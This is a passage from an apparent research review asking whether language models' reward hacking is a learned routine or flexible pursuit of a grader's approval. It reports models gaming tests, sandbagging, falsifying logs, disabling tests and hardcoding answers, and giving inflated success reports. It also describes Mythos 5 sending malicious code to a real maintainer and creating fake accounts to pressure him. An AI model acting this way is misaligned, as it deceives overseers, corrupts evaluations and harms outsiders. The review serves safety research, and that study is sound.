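If *a* is 0.2 and the penalty for a rejected cheat is 1, cheating earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the agent should stop and report the faulty test. The 68% that went on cheating may have treated the penalty as unlikely to apply, or they may not have been weighing rewards. The reviewer experiment is also hard to explain as reward calculation, because a reviewer that reads the code may well approve a correct solution that fails a bad test.

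Vaid suggests that agents get a working method from the record as well as permission to cheat. In support of this, 74 of 84 agents still copied a cheat when the record had no labels, compared with 81 of 84 when it had them. A better test of sensitivity to reward would tell agents that one reviewer judges everyone's work and approves correct code even if it fails the faulty test. Cheating would then be clearly worse than honesty because the reviewer would reject it, and agents that kept copying would be following a routine or imitating their teammates.

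### Comparing the transfer experiments

A narrow routine explains the results least well where the model used a different exploit in the test from the one it had learned. The evidence for reward pursuit is strongest where information about the grader changed the model's behaviour and the model had no example to copy.

| Study | What changed between training or first exposure and the test | Result | Reading it favours |
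|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Flattery and stated scores, then other temptations | 2.6 times as much cheating | More reasoning about graders, or weaker safeguards |
| Denison and colleagues | Lesser exploits, then editing the reward code | Very rare tampering | At most a weak general drive |
| Marks and colleagues | Some reward-model biases, then others known only from text | Exploited the new biases | Use of beliefs about the grader, or imitation |
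| Taylor and colleagues | Harmless exploits, then more serious ones | Cheating spread | A learned character, or reward pursuit |
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Code gaming, then sycophancy, and the reverse | Increases of 22.5 and 24.1 points | A broad change, of unclear kind |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Disabling a check, then fitting visible tests | Up to 41% of passing solutions | A broad tendency to satisfy tests |
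| EleutherAI | 13 kinds of exploit, then 13 others | About 25% in one model, under 5% in another | Different readings for different models |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Coding tasks, then similar and more distant ones | Large rise nearby, small rises further away | Context-dependent routines |
| Yudelson and colleagues | Varied coding exploits, then unfamiliar tasks | Uneven transfer | A toolkit, perhaps with a weak drive |
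| Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues | Another agent's code, then a different problem | From 0% to 84.9%, depending on the model | Imitation |
| Vaid | An accepted cheat, then a new problem with the same flaw | 70% against 32% in one conversation | Use of information still in context, or imitation |

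## How reward-seeking differs between training, tests and everyday use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its benchmark of long tasks because the model cheated so often. A programmer who uses the same model almost every day says in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that it practically never cheats on his own work. He contrasts the two cases and argues that models may behave differently in *graded episodes*, which are tasks with a definite goal and a score at the end, like those in reinforcement learning and benchmarks.

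The essay argues that Sol would be nearly useless if it treated every request the way it treats METR's tasks. When the programmer asks it to compare two designs for a program, it discusses them sensibly rather than looking for an answer key that doesn't exist. When he asks for code, it writes the code, and it is so reluctant to touch existing tests that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones. The design discussions are weak evidence that Sol doesn't cheat in everyday use, because it is hard to say what cheating on them would mean. The coding work is better evidence, since a model could easily edit the tests, and he watches its commands closely enough to catch obvious attempts.

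### Habits that survive a complaint

The essay divides the unwanted effects of reinforcement learning into "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit", a division that closely matches the one between learned routines and flexible reward pursuit. Giving the model new evidence during the conversation distinguishes the two, because only reward pursuit adapts to it. The essay claims that almost all the faults people meet in everyday use are reflexes.

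Its main example is the writing style of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The essay speculates that AI judges gave higher scores to certain phrases in training, presumably because someone at Anthropic thought users would like them. If a user tells Fable that these phrases are irritating, it can explain accurately why they don't work on that person. It then uses them again, though an agent trying to please the user would have stopped.

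The essay also gives a hypothetical example of such a reflex in hacking. Suppose every training environment had the same security hole, and one command always exploited it. The model might then run that command at the start of every session on a customer's machine, where it can't work, and keep trying it between useful tasks. A model this rigid would be annoying, but it could never break into a system it hadn't seen before.

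The complaint about Fable's style is a weaker test than it looks. In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter has to make the outcome the animal is working for less valuable to it. A user's complaint takes away the user's approval, but not the judge's. If Fable writes for a judge that checks for certain phrases regardless of whether the user liked them, it should keep using them however much the user objects. A footnote in the essay comes close to this point, with the argument that a judge of user satisfaction would notice an unhappy user, so the real judge must be checking for something more superficial.

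Fable's persistence is therefore evidence against the idea that it is trying to satisfy the user. It could still be following a habit, or flexibly pursuing the approval of a judge with fixed tastes. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to convince Fable that the judge now dislikes the phrases, which is the kind of change in belief that the grader gap measures.

### The case that everyday use is worse than this

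Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026) describes a much worse experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early and said it had finished. Its reports often contained long lists of achievements with tick marks, but left out or played down what it had skipped. Agents working alone for long periods on very hard tasks quite often cheated without making this clear. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that kind of cheating.

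Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other things. He suspects a large part of it, perhaps most, comes from a patchwork of motivations that did well in training, and he doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work. His view is fairly close to that of the LessWrong essay, which classes all the catalogued behaviours as reflexes because the same surface behaviour persists despite attempts to prevent it.

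Some details don't fit this classification well. The models tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it wasn't obvious whether they had finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, they often made excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit, but they were much more responsive to even a hint from a human user. When asked directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. Behaviour that depends on who is checking and what they can see looks more like reward pursuit than a verbal tic. However, a message from a human is also a cue, and training may have taught the models a different routine for it.

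Bronson Schoen, who worked on the belief experiments with Højmark and colleagues, commented on the LessWrong essay and argued that its thesis was empirically wrong and relied too much on one person's experience. In his view, models hack with some regularity in ordinary coding, and nobody claims they do so all the time. He cited the belief experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader will reward.

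The essay's author replied that he was already convinced of this. He also found it plausible that many people see hacking in everyday coding, and said this fits his argument that behaviour depends on context. Schoen considered this a much weaker and more reasonable claim than the essay's general impression. In Schoen's paraphrase, the rigidity of a model's reward-seeking probably varies with context, reward-seeking is less common in deployment, and the behaviour there may be of a different kind. Neither of them thinks that models are always reward-seekers or that they never are, but they still disagree about how common the everyday cases are and whether those cases have the same cause as the dramatic ones in tests.

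They also disagree about where the good behaviour comes from. The essay calls it remarkable that Sol keeps getting better at software design, which is hard to grade automatically, while the ruthlessness it learned alongside its other skills does not carry over. Schoen suspects that the companies do grade software design, with one model writing the criteria and another scoring the work against them. If so, Sol's behaviour in a design discussion may be reward-seeking rather than luck, because sensible design advice would earn reward.

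### Scores, long runs and hard tasks

The essay's most useful evidence is an informal comparison. Its author sometimes had a model, usually a recent Claude, improve a piece of work while an AI judge scored each attempt. The model would focus too narrowly on the score and find ways to raise it that missed the point. He then gave the model the judge's criteria but told it to use its own judgement and not calculate scores. The results were perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard, but far closer to what he had wanted.

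The model knew the judge's criteria in the second version, so ignorance of them can't explain why it behaved better. But one version effectively asked for a high number and the other for good judgement, so an obedient model would respond differently to them even if it had no interest in reward. A cleaner comparison would ask for good judgement in both versions and display a score in only one.

One commenter suggested that the important difference is how long a model works without a person checking in. Training tasks are mostly long unsupervised runs, while in an ordinary coding session a person gives frequent guidance. The catalogue from Redwood Research fits this explanation well. Greenblatt often runs agents autonomously on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he expects fewer problems when people work closely with a model on typical programming. With Opus 4.6, the early stopping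 tended to begin after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well into a long run.

The same commenter once told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and came back hours later to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers into the code for 10 others. The case fits both explanations, because this was real work for a user, but a loop that runs until every test passes also closely resembles a graded episode.

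Difficulty is another possible explanation. A different commenter spent hours working on a damaged hard drive with Claude Sonnet 5 and found that the model's odd behaviour grew more extreme as it failed. In training, an honest failure earns no reward, so a stuck model has the most to gain from a trick. Researchers would need to vary the displayed score, the time without human contact and the difficulty independently to separate their effects. The essay describes its own hypothesis about graded episodes as untested but easy to test.

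### Reasoning about grading over the course of training

In a March 2026 study of metagaming for OpenAI, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya measured how often a model reasons about grading. They followed o3 through part of its capabilities-focused RL and then compared a late checkpoint with the released model. Over this stretch of training, the rate at which o3 wrote during alignment tests that its alignment might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero.

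Metagaming, a broader category, rose on both kinds of test. It includes, for example, worrying about hidden tests without asking whether the current setting is training or deployment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on a task that pushes the model to falsify log entries, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it afterwards. Training seems to have affected how readily the model thought about grading more than its ability to recognise tests.

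In one task, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and tested two versions with opposite incentives. In the default version, they told it that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave a model seeking deployment a reason to answer badly on purpose, or *sandbag*. In the other version, they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Over training, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to sandbag.

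A fixed response to the word "evaluation" can't explain this result, because both versions described an evaluation. But the result doesn't prove that the model was pursuing deployment. When a low score blocks deployment, honest effort serves any goal the model might have, so it has little to think about. When the model is told to answer questions but also told that a high score blocks deployment, it would have more to think about even if it were only trying to understand its instructions.

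As metagaming increased, misbehaviour on many of the alignment tests either became more common or stayed at a similarly high rate. In one task, the model fills in a private survey about what powers it would like to have, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers seem power-seeking. The model reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour started high and ended at about the same level. The researchers also saw very little successful reward hacking in training over this period, so the model probably didn't learn to think about graders by being rewarded for hacks. Working out how an answer will be scored can also help a model earn reward honestly.

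The released o3 had gone through safety training, but metagaming didn't fall consistently:

| Task | Metagaming, late RL to released o3 | Misaligned actions, late RL to released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim success | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |
| Log falsification | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

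The second row looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Both rates went up in the third row, which is hard to reconcile with any general cure. OpenAI suggests that metagaming could survive because a model that gets an alignment task wrong in training can improve by slightly adjusting its guess about what the task rewards. That may be an easier change than acquiring the intended motive.

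### Why the rates in real traffic look so low

OpenAI also looked for metagaming in ordinary use. A monitor flagged about 0.01% of recent conversations from the company's internal use of Codex, and people confirmed those cases. In public ChatGPT traffic, the figure was about 0.03% of the assistant's turns. Both rates are far below the 58.3% on the impossible coding task, which suggests that metagaming almost disappears outside tests.

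The comparison is misleading because the alignment tests deliberately create conflicts that give a model reason to think about oversight, whereas most real requests contain no such conflict. We would expect a tiny rate in everyday traffic even if a model reasoned about graders every time it faced a real temptation. The traffic figures also include only cases that people confirmed, so they leave out any metagaming that the monitor missed or the model didn't write down.

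The two traffic figures can't be compared with each other either. They come from different models, and the Codex figure is a share of conversations while the ChatGPT figure is a share of turns. If a typical ChatGPT conversation had ten assistant turns, and metagaming were equally likely in each, 0.03% of turns would mean about 0.3% of conversations, which would be thirty times the Codex figure instead of three times.

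The LessWrong essay raises a more basic objection to these measurements. Whether a thought counts as metagaming depends on what is part of the task, and the model can only guess this from the text. Two people may send the same coding task when only one of them wants the model to think about how its work will be checked. The essay's main example is a transcript in which o3 has to say whether a passage is part of a process developers use to oversee it. It is hard to see how the model could answer without thinking about who wrote the question and why.

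Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition, but thought that many cases were clear. In one, the model is told not to use code for a calculation, and decides to comply because a monitor that the task never mentions might catch it. He said he had included the confusing transcript to show how tangled such reasoning can become. The essay's author called the study's findings eye-opening. His objection to the definition matters more for the absolute rates than for the trend, since a loosely defined category can still become more common.

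### Safety training that stops at the chat window

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Mallen and Shlegeris's example of a model that gamed its reward in coding but behaved well in chat. Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to hack, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

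The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Its good behaviour was thus roughly limited to the kinds of situations the safety training covered. Making that training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

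Someone who had only talked with this model would have had no reason to suspect it. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, misalignment that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger, so a test without that trigger can miss it.

o3 developed differently. OpenAI gave the late checkpoint, which had not had any safety training, some of the same evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, including one that asks about the model's goals. It found no misaligned answers or reasoning. Yet this is the checkpoint that falsified logs 95.2% of the time. A model can evidently show a large difference between answering questions and carrying out tasks before safety training has begun.

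### Replays of a real attack

A serious incident in July 2026 let researchers examine this difference more closely. In a security exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

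The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this belief led to the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the moment before it. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

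After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks, while the facts that made the attack wrong stopped none. A routine that simply ran to completion would have continued despite the prohibition too. None of the 16 additions changed whether capturing the flag would count as success, so a model pursuing success had as much reason to attack a real maintainer as a simulated one. This fits the LessWrong essay's proposal that models respond to whether a task looks graded, which is separate from whether it is real. A direct test of the proposal would also have needed to vary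 the scoring in the replays.

The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use AI assistants also have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the model's explanations, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is to complete the assigned task. But a model aiming only to finish its task would have behaved the same way here as one aiming for the grader's approval.

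In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model said in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

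Sol's 7% was measured with the hacking safeguards switched off, so the same safeguards may hide its cheating from ordinary users. They probably don't explain the experience described in the LessWrong essay, because its author could not remember them ever interrupting his work with Sol.

### Four explanations for the difference

Models could behave better in everyday use for at least four reasons. One is that a displayed score or a test suite may trigger learned routines that ordinary conversation doesn't. Another is that the model may pursue a grader's approval flexibly and correctly infer that nobody is grading an ordinary request.

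A commenter on the essay proposed another possibility, that the *graders are too varied to guess*. Some training tasks probably resemble everyday requests and have complicated criteria. A model that can't work out those criteria may do best by being sensible and helpful, whether or not it thinks someone is grading it. Finally, *safety training* may have removed the tendency to game tasks, or masked it in the settings that training covered.

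These explanations make different predictions if one takes each of them alone:

| Experiment | Learned routines | Correct inference | Graders too varied | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a score on an everyday task and convince the model that nobody will use it | More gaming | No change | No change | More gaming only if safety training lacked scored tasks |
| Convince the model that someone will grade an ordinary conversation, without saying how | No change | The model tries to guess what the grader wants | No change | No change in familiar settings |
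| Tell the model the exact, flawed rule that will decide its grade | No change | More gaming | More gaming | More gaming only if safety training lacked such cases |
| Repeat the everyday tasks with a checkpoint from before safety training | No change | No change | No change | More gaming |

Learned routines explain Fable's style well, and perhaps some of the false reports of success. They explain the behaviour in tests much less well, since the late o3 checkpoint decoded hints about reward from an obscure programming language and Mythos 5 devised a new attack for the situation it was in. Routines may still contribute to the behaviour in tests. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, for instance, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint despite a warning that an audit was almost certain, though it may have thought the warning was a bluff.

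The correct-inference explanation requires models to recognise everyday use, which the essay argues is easy. Its author thinks he could sort his own prompts from benchmark prompts almost perfectly, and that a model could even recognise his writing style. But a model that can tell everyday use from tests may not base its behaviour on the difference. When OpenAI altered o3's internal activity along a direction meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment", the model behaved better on some tests and worse on others. The researchers took this as a sign that this distinction isn't the one that matters for o3's behaviour. Whether a task has a grader is a different distinction, since OpenAI may also monitor and score a model in deployment.

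In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated far more often once they knew how the system accepted code, which resembles the third row of the table. This result fits both correct inference and varied graders, unless the agents read the rule as permission to cheat. The test in the second row would distinguish these two explanations, but none of these studies has tried it on ordinary conversations.

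The varied-graders explanation does not easily account for the essay's comparison of scores and criteria, because the model behaved well even when it could read exactly what the judge looked for. Another commenter objected that, if AI judges score many training conversations, a determined reward-seeker could try to manipulate the judge. This would work however complicated the criteria were, yet the commenter knew of no developer that had reported models attempting it. Perhaps models never found a successful manipulation during training, so reward had nothing to reinforce.

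Safety training clearly produced the difference in the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. It probably isn't the whole explanation for o3, which gave harmless answers about its goals before it had any safety training. A fair test would be to give the late o3 checkpoint the kind of everyday programming that the LessWrong essay describes. If it hacked constantly there, safety training would explain much of the good behaviour of later models.

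It is even harder to tell whether reward-seeking has been removed or only masked, especially in newer models. In the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. But they also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of attempts. The newer models may have better motives, or they may just be better at recognizing such tests.

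One response is to build tests from real conversations, a method called deployment simulation, so that the model has nothing artificial to detect. The LessWrong essay cites this method as proof that developers can make tests realistic if they try. It should work well for common faults such as overselling, but less well for attacks like the one in July, because few real conversations give a model a task that hacking a stranger would help it finish.

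## Devaluation tests and internal interventions for language models

Psychologists tested whether a rat pressed a lever from habit by spoiling the food and seeing if the rat kept pressing. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how to run the same test on an AI agent. They are interested in psychiatry, but the design also suits testing whether a language model repeats routines or pursues reward. They acknowledge that it is only a proposal and that nobody has run it.

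### The proposed experiment

Their example is compulsivity, which means repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. They want to separate two explanations that de Wit and colleagues considered for it in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One is that habits are too strong. The other is that goal-directed control is too weak, in this case because people don't understand well enough which response leads to which outcome.

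Schulz and Scheuber would train two identical copies of an agent to give particular responses to particular cues, one copy briefly and the other at length. They would then make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling it about the change. Next, they would present the old cues again without feedback, so the agent can't learn during the test. They would also test whether the agent can still identify which response earns which outcome. Finally, they would silence the network pathway that leads directly from cue to response and see whether the agent stops giving the response that earns the worthless outcome.

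| | Habits are too strong | Goal-directed control is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent persists | Only after long training | After brief and long training alike |
| Knowledge of which response earns what | Intact | Impaired |
| Effect of silencing the pathway | The agent stops | The agent persists |

The last row depends on finding such a pathway, and Schulz and Scheuber concede that present-day networks rarely have such cleanly separable parts. Researchers did find an editable plan inside the Sokoban-playing network. But a language model is far larger, and its routines and reasoning may use many of the same components.

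### Making a check worthless

To adapt the design to reward-seeking, suppose a coding agent can earn reward in two ways. Editing a test file makes a build check pass, adding comments to the code makes a style check pass, and the grader gives a point for each check passed. After training, the experimenters convince the agent that the grader no longer counts the build check. An agent that flexibly pursues reward should stop editing test files but keep adding comments. If it stops doing both, it is not responding specifically to the change in the build check's value.

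The silent version of the design is hard to apply to a language model. A rat eats the food and feels ill, but a language model normally never sees its reward. The training algorithm may not change the model either. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used a common algorithm that has a model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns zero, the rewards don't differ and the algorithm leaves the model unchanged. If attempts without the edit earned more, the algorithm would train the edit away directly, which would be retraining rather than devaluation.

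Synthetic documents can avoid this problem. As in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, one copy of the agent could learn from them that the grader no longer counts the build check, and another copy that it no longer counts the style check. Each copy then serves as a control for the other. Stating the change in the prompt would be easier, but an agent might stop editing test files because it took the statement as a request.

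Editing a test file must also have a downside for the agent, or it has no reason to stop just because the edit earns nothing. Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) deals with a similar problem by deducting 0.2 points whenever a small language model gives a certain answer, while success earns 1 point. Making the coding agent choose one of its two actions in each task would also work.

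Even then, an agent might persist because it wants a green build check for its own sake, which would be one of the drives that Mallen and Shlegeris ascribe to a kludge. This agent would still value the green check after the grader's points had lost their value. Locking the test file would help to identify such an agent. An agent with only the edit routine would try the edit and get stuck, while one that wants a green check would look for another way to get it.

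A second version of the experiment could keep the build check valuable but teach the agent that editing the file no longer turns the check green. As in the lever example, an agent that has stored only a prediction of where each action leads can pass the first test and fail this one. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment on people with separate learning, relearning and test phases. In that design, either change would be made in the relearning phase.

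### A copy that reads its training history

Language models are trained on text about rats that keep pressing levers, people with compulsions and AIs that crave reward, so a model could persist in an action because that is what happens in such texts. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem with a study in which GPT-4 answered an anxiety questionnaire. Its score was higher after it was given an account of a traumatic event, but less so if a relaxation text followed. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted both changes and their approximate size. GPT-4's answers were therefore what one would expect from a system that continues text about anxious people.

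Such forecasts work only when the cause is a text that other models can also read. For changes that training makes to the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before training, with the training examples or a description of the training history in its context. In the coding example, the description might be that the agent had completed 20,000 tasks, edited the test file in nearly all of them and received full reward. The told copy then goes through the same devaluation and test, with the description still in its context.

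If the told copy also keeps editing test files, reading about the history is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment gives no evidence that training created a habit. If the told copy stops and the trained copy doesn't, training had an effect that the description did not. But the experimenters must first show that the told copy can use such a description on some other task, since a weak model might ignore it.

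Reading about an experience can also affect an agent differently from having it. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock, by watching someone else get one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had only been told about the shock did not. Similarly, o3 cheated more after losing a practice game, but being told about a loss made no significant difference. So if the told copy stops, that is only moderate evidence that the trained copy acquired a habit.

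Results from the told copy also can't rule out that reward strengthened a character the model already knew from text, such as a corner-cutting programmer. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber would ask an untrained copy to play the character, or would remove the character's internal feature from the trained copy.

None of the 43 studies in the review included a told copy. One of these studies was the experiment in which Claude occasionally rewrote its own reward code after training on lesser exploits. The review classifies that result as untested against the possibility that the model was extrapolating from text.

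Silencing a pathway avoids the problem more cleanly because the prompt stays the same, so a change in behavior cannot be a response to new information about the situation.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Before devaluation, the briefly trained copy edits the test file in 90% of tasks and the extensively trained copy in 95%. After both have learned that the build check no longer counts, the rates are 20% and 80%. A simple index is

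sensitivity = 1 − (rate after ÷ rate before)

This gives 1 − 20/90 = 0.78 after brief training and 1 − 80/95 = 0.16 after long training, where 0 means no change and 1 means the agent stopped completely. If both copies add comments as often as before, the difference suggests that a habit formed with practice.

The control action can change this conclusion. Suppose that the briefly trained copy also added comments less often, down from 90% to 30% of the time. Dividing the proportional change in edits by that in comments, then subtracting the result from 1, gives 1 − (20/90)/(30/90) = 0.33. More than half of the apparent sensitivity would then be due to a general drop in activity.

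Long training can also lower the index without producing a habit, because it pushes the starting rate towards 100%. In the briefly trained copy, the odds of an edit fell from 9:1 to 1:4, a factor of 36. The same proportional fall in odds from a starting rate of 95% would leave a rate of about 35% and an index of only 0.64. The 80% in the example is far above 35%, so the conclusion still holds, but a smaller difference between the copies might be due only to the higher starting rate.

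The experimenters would also need several pairs of copies, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that training runs with the same settings could end with opposite behaviour.

| Edits after brief training | Edits after long training | Other results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Comments continue | Flexible pursuit of the grader's points |
| Fall | Continue | The agent knows what each action earns and that the build check is worthless | A routine that long training produced |
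| Continue | Continue | The agent confuses what the two actions earn | Weak knowledge of outcomes |
| Continue | Continue | The agent thinks that the build check still counts | Failure to notice the change |
| Continue | Continue | The agent knows all this, but finds another way to turn the check green if the file is locked | A wish for the check itself |
| Fall | Fall | Comments fall too | General caution, perhaps from suspecting a test |
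| Fall only after an announcement | Fall only after an announcement | Copies that learned the same fact from documents know it but keep editing | Obedience to the announcement |
| Fall | Continue | Told copies with short and long histories do the same | Possibly extrapolation from text about habits |

The third and fourth rows depend on finding out what the agent knows, but asking it is not always reliable. When Højmark and colleagues asked a reward-hacking model what users prefer, it sometimes searched for the answer instead of giving one.

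### What happens when the rewarded action changes

The language model experiments closest to devaluation test *reversal*, in which the action that used to work stops working and a different one starts to. The model still sees the results of its actions, so if it persists with the old one, it is slow to learn from failure. Devaluation tests whether a model can adjust before it fails, and a model that switches after a reversal might still be unable to do that.

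Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built small language models for this purpose, so that they knew exactly what the models had learned beforehand. The models read 9 million text games in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. If that share is ν, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures of the key is

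π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ]

When ν is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice before switching.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities above. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. In both cases, the models more often chose the tool they had already favored. Their choices did not shift toward the key overall, even though the key had earned most of their reward.

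When the original games showed someone switching in time in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, however, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the models' small initial tendency to switch. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Longer training made these models more flexible because it gave them enough successful switches to strengthen the tendency.

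The runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules tested, including in one case a rule where the model had never tried the alternative tool during training. This looks more general than a separate habit for each object. However, "if the usual tool fails, try the other one" could itself be a routine triggered by failure.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studied larger models in 90-turn scheduling sessions. Three groups of tools could do the same job, but only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group could change without warning. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each called exactly the same groups on every turn in 66% of the periods after a possible change, compared with 50% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9% for GPT-5.5. Calling the same groups makes sense if they still work.

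The first time a group that had never been reliable became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns and the other models between 39% and 66%. GPT-5.5 did this partly by calling the other groups as well, so it didn't need to know which one was working. Ye then instructed the agents to reuse whatever had last worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for how consistently it called the reliable group rose from 0.14 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently track the changes closely but had not been doing so before the instruction.

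*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model finetuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a reversal task. One option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's preference shifted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it didn't shift at all.

One reversal task can get closer to devaluation. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a model learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, and occasionally all four correct answers swap at once. After an error on one word, a model that has learned that the answers swap together can change its other three answers before getting feedback on them, whereas a model that stores a separate response for each word has to get each one wrong first. The first answer to each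 word after a swap therefore distinguishes the two better than overall accuracy does.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* tests a different part of the animal work, the connection between actions and rewards. One copy of a small model gets a reward 90% of the time after the right answer and 10% of the time after any other, a difference (ΔP) of 0.8. A second copy gets the same rewards whatever it answers, so its ΔP is zero. Schulz and Scheuber report that, in a version where both copies also carried out the same actions, the copy with control later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. Whether rewards depend on actions can thus have a lasting effect on a model's weights. However, the experiment measures how fast a model learns afterwards, not whether its existing behaviour is habitual.

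### Looking for the grader inside Claude

Evidence from inside the network might separate the explanations when behaviour can't. Written reasoning is a poor substitute for that evidence. In the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied, 30–32% of transcripts contained reasoning about graders, but 39–42% contained actions aimed at the grader, so at least 7% contained such an action without any such reasoning.

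Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for unwritten reasoning of this kind. The company sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and chose 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each. A natural language autoencoder translated the network's activity at each token into a short text description. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether each description concerned a grader or a marking scheme. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such descriptions even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

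A second classifier found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of the hidden awareness was exploitative.

Both figures are rough. Fifty tokens are a small part of a long episode, so the true rate of awareness could be higher. The translation tool also sometimes produces wrong descriptions. The rates are averages over training and may not hold for the finished model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

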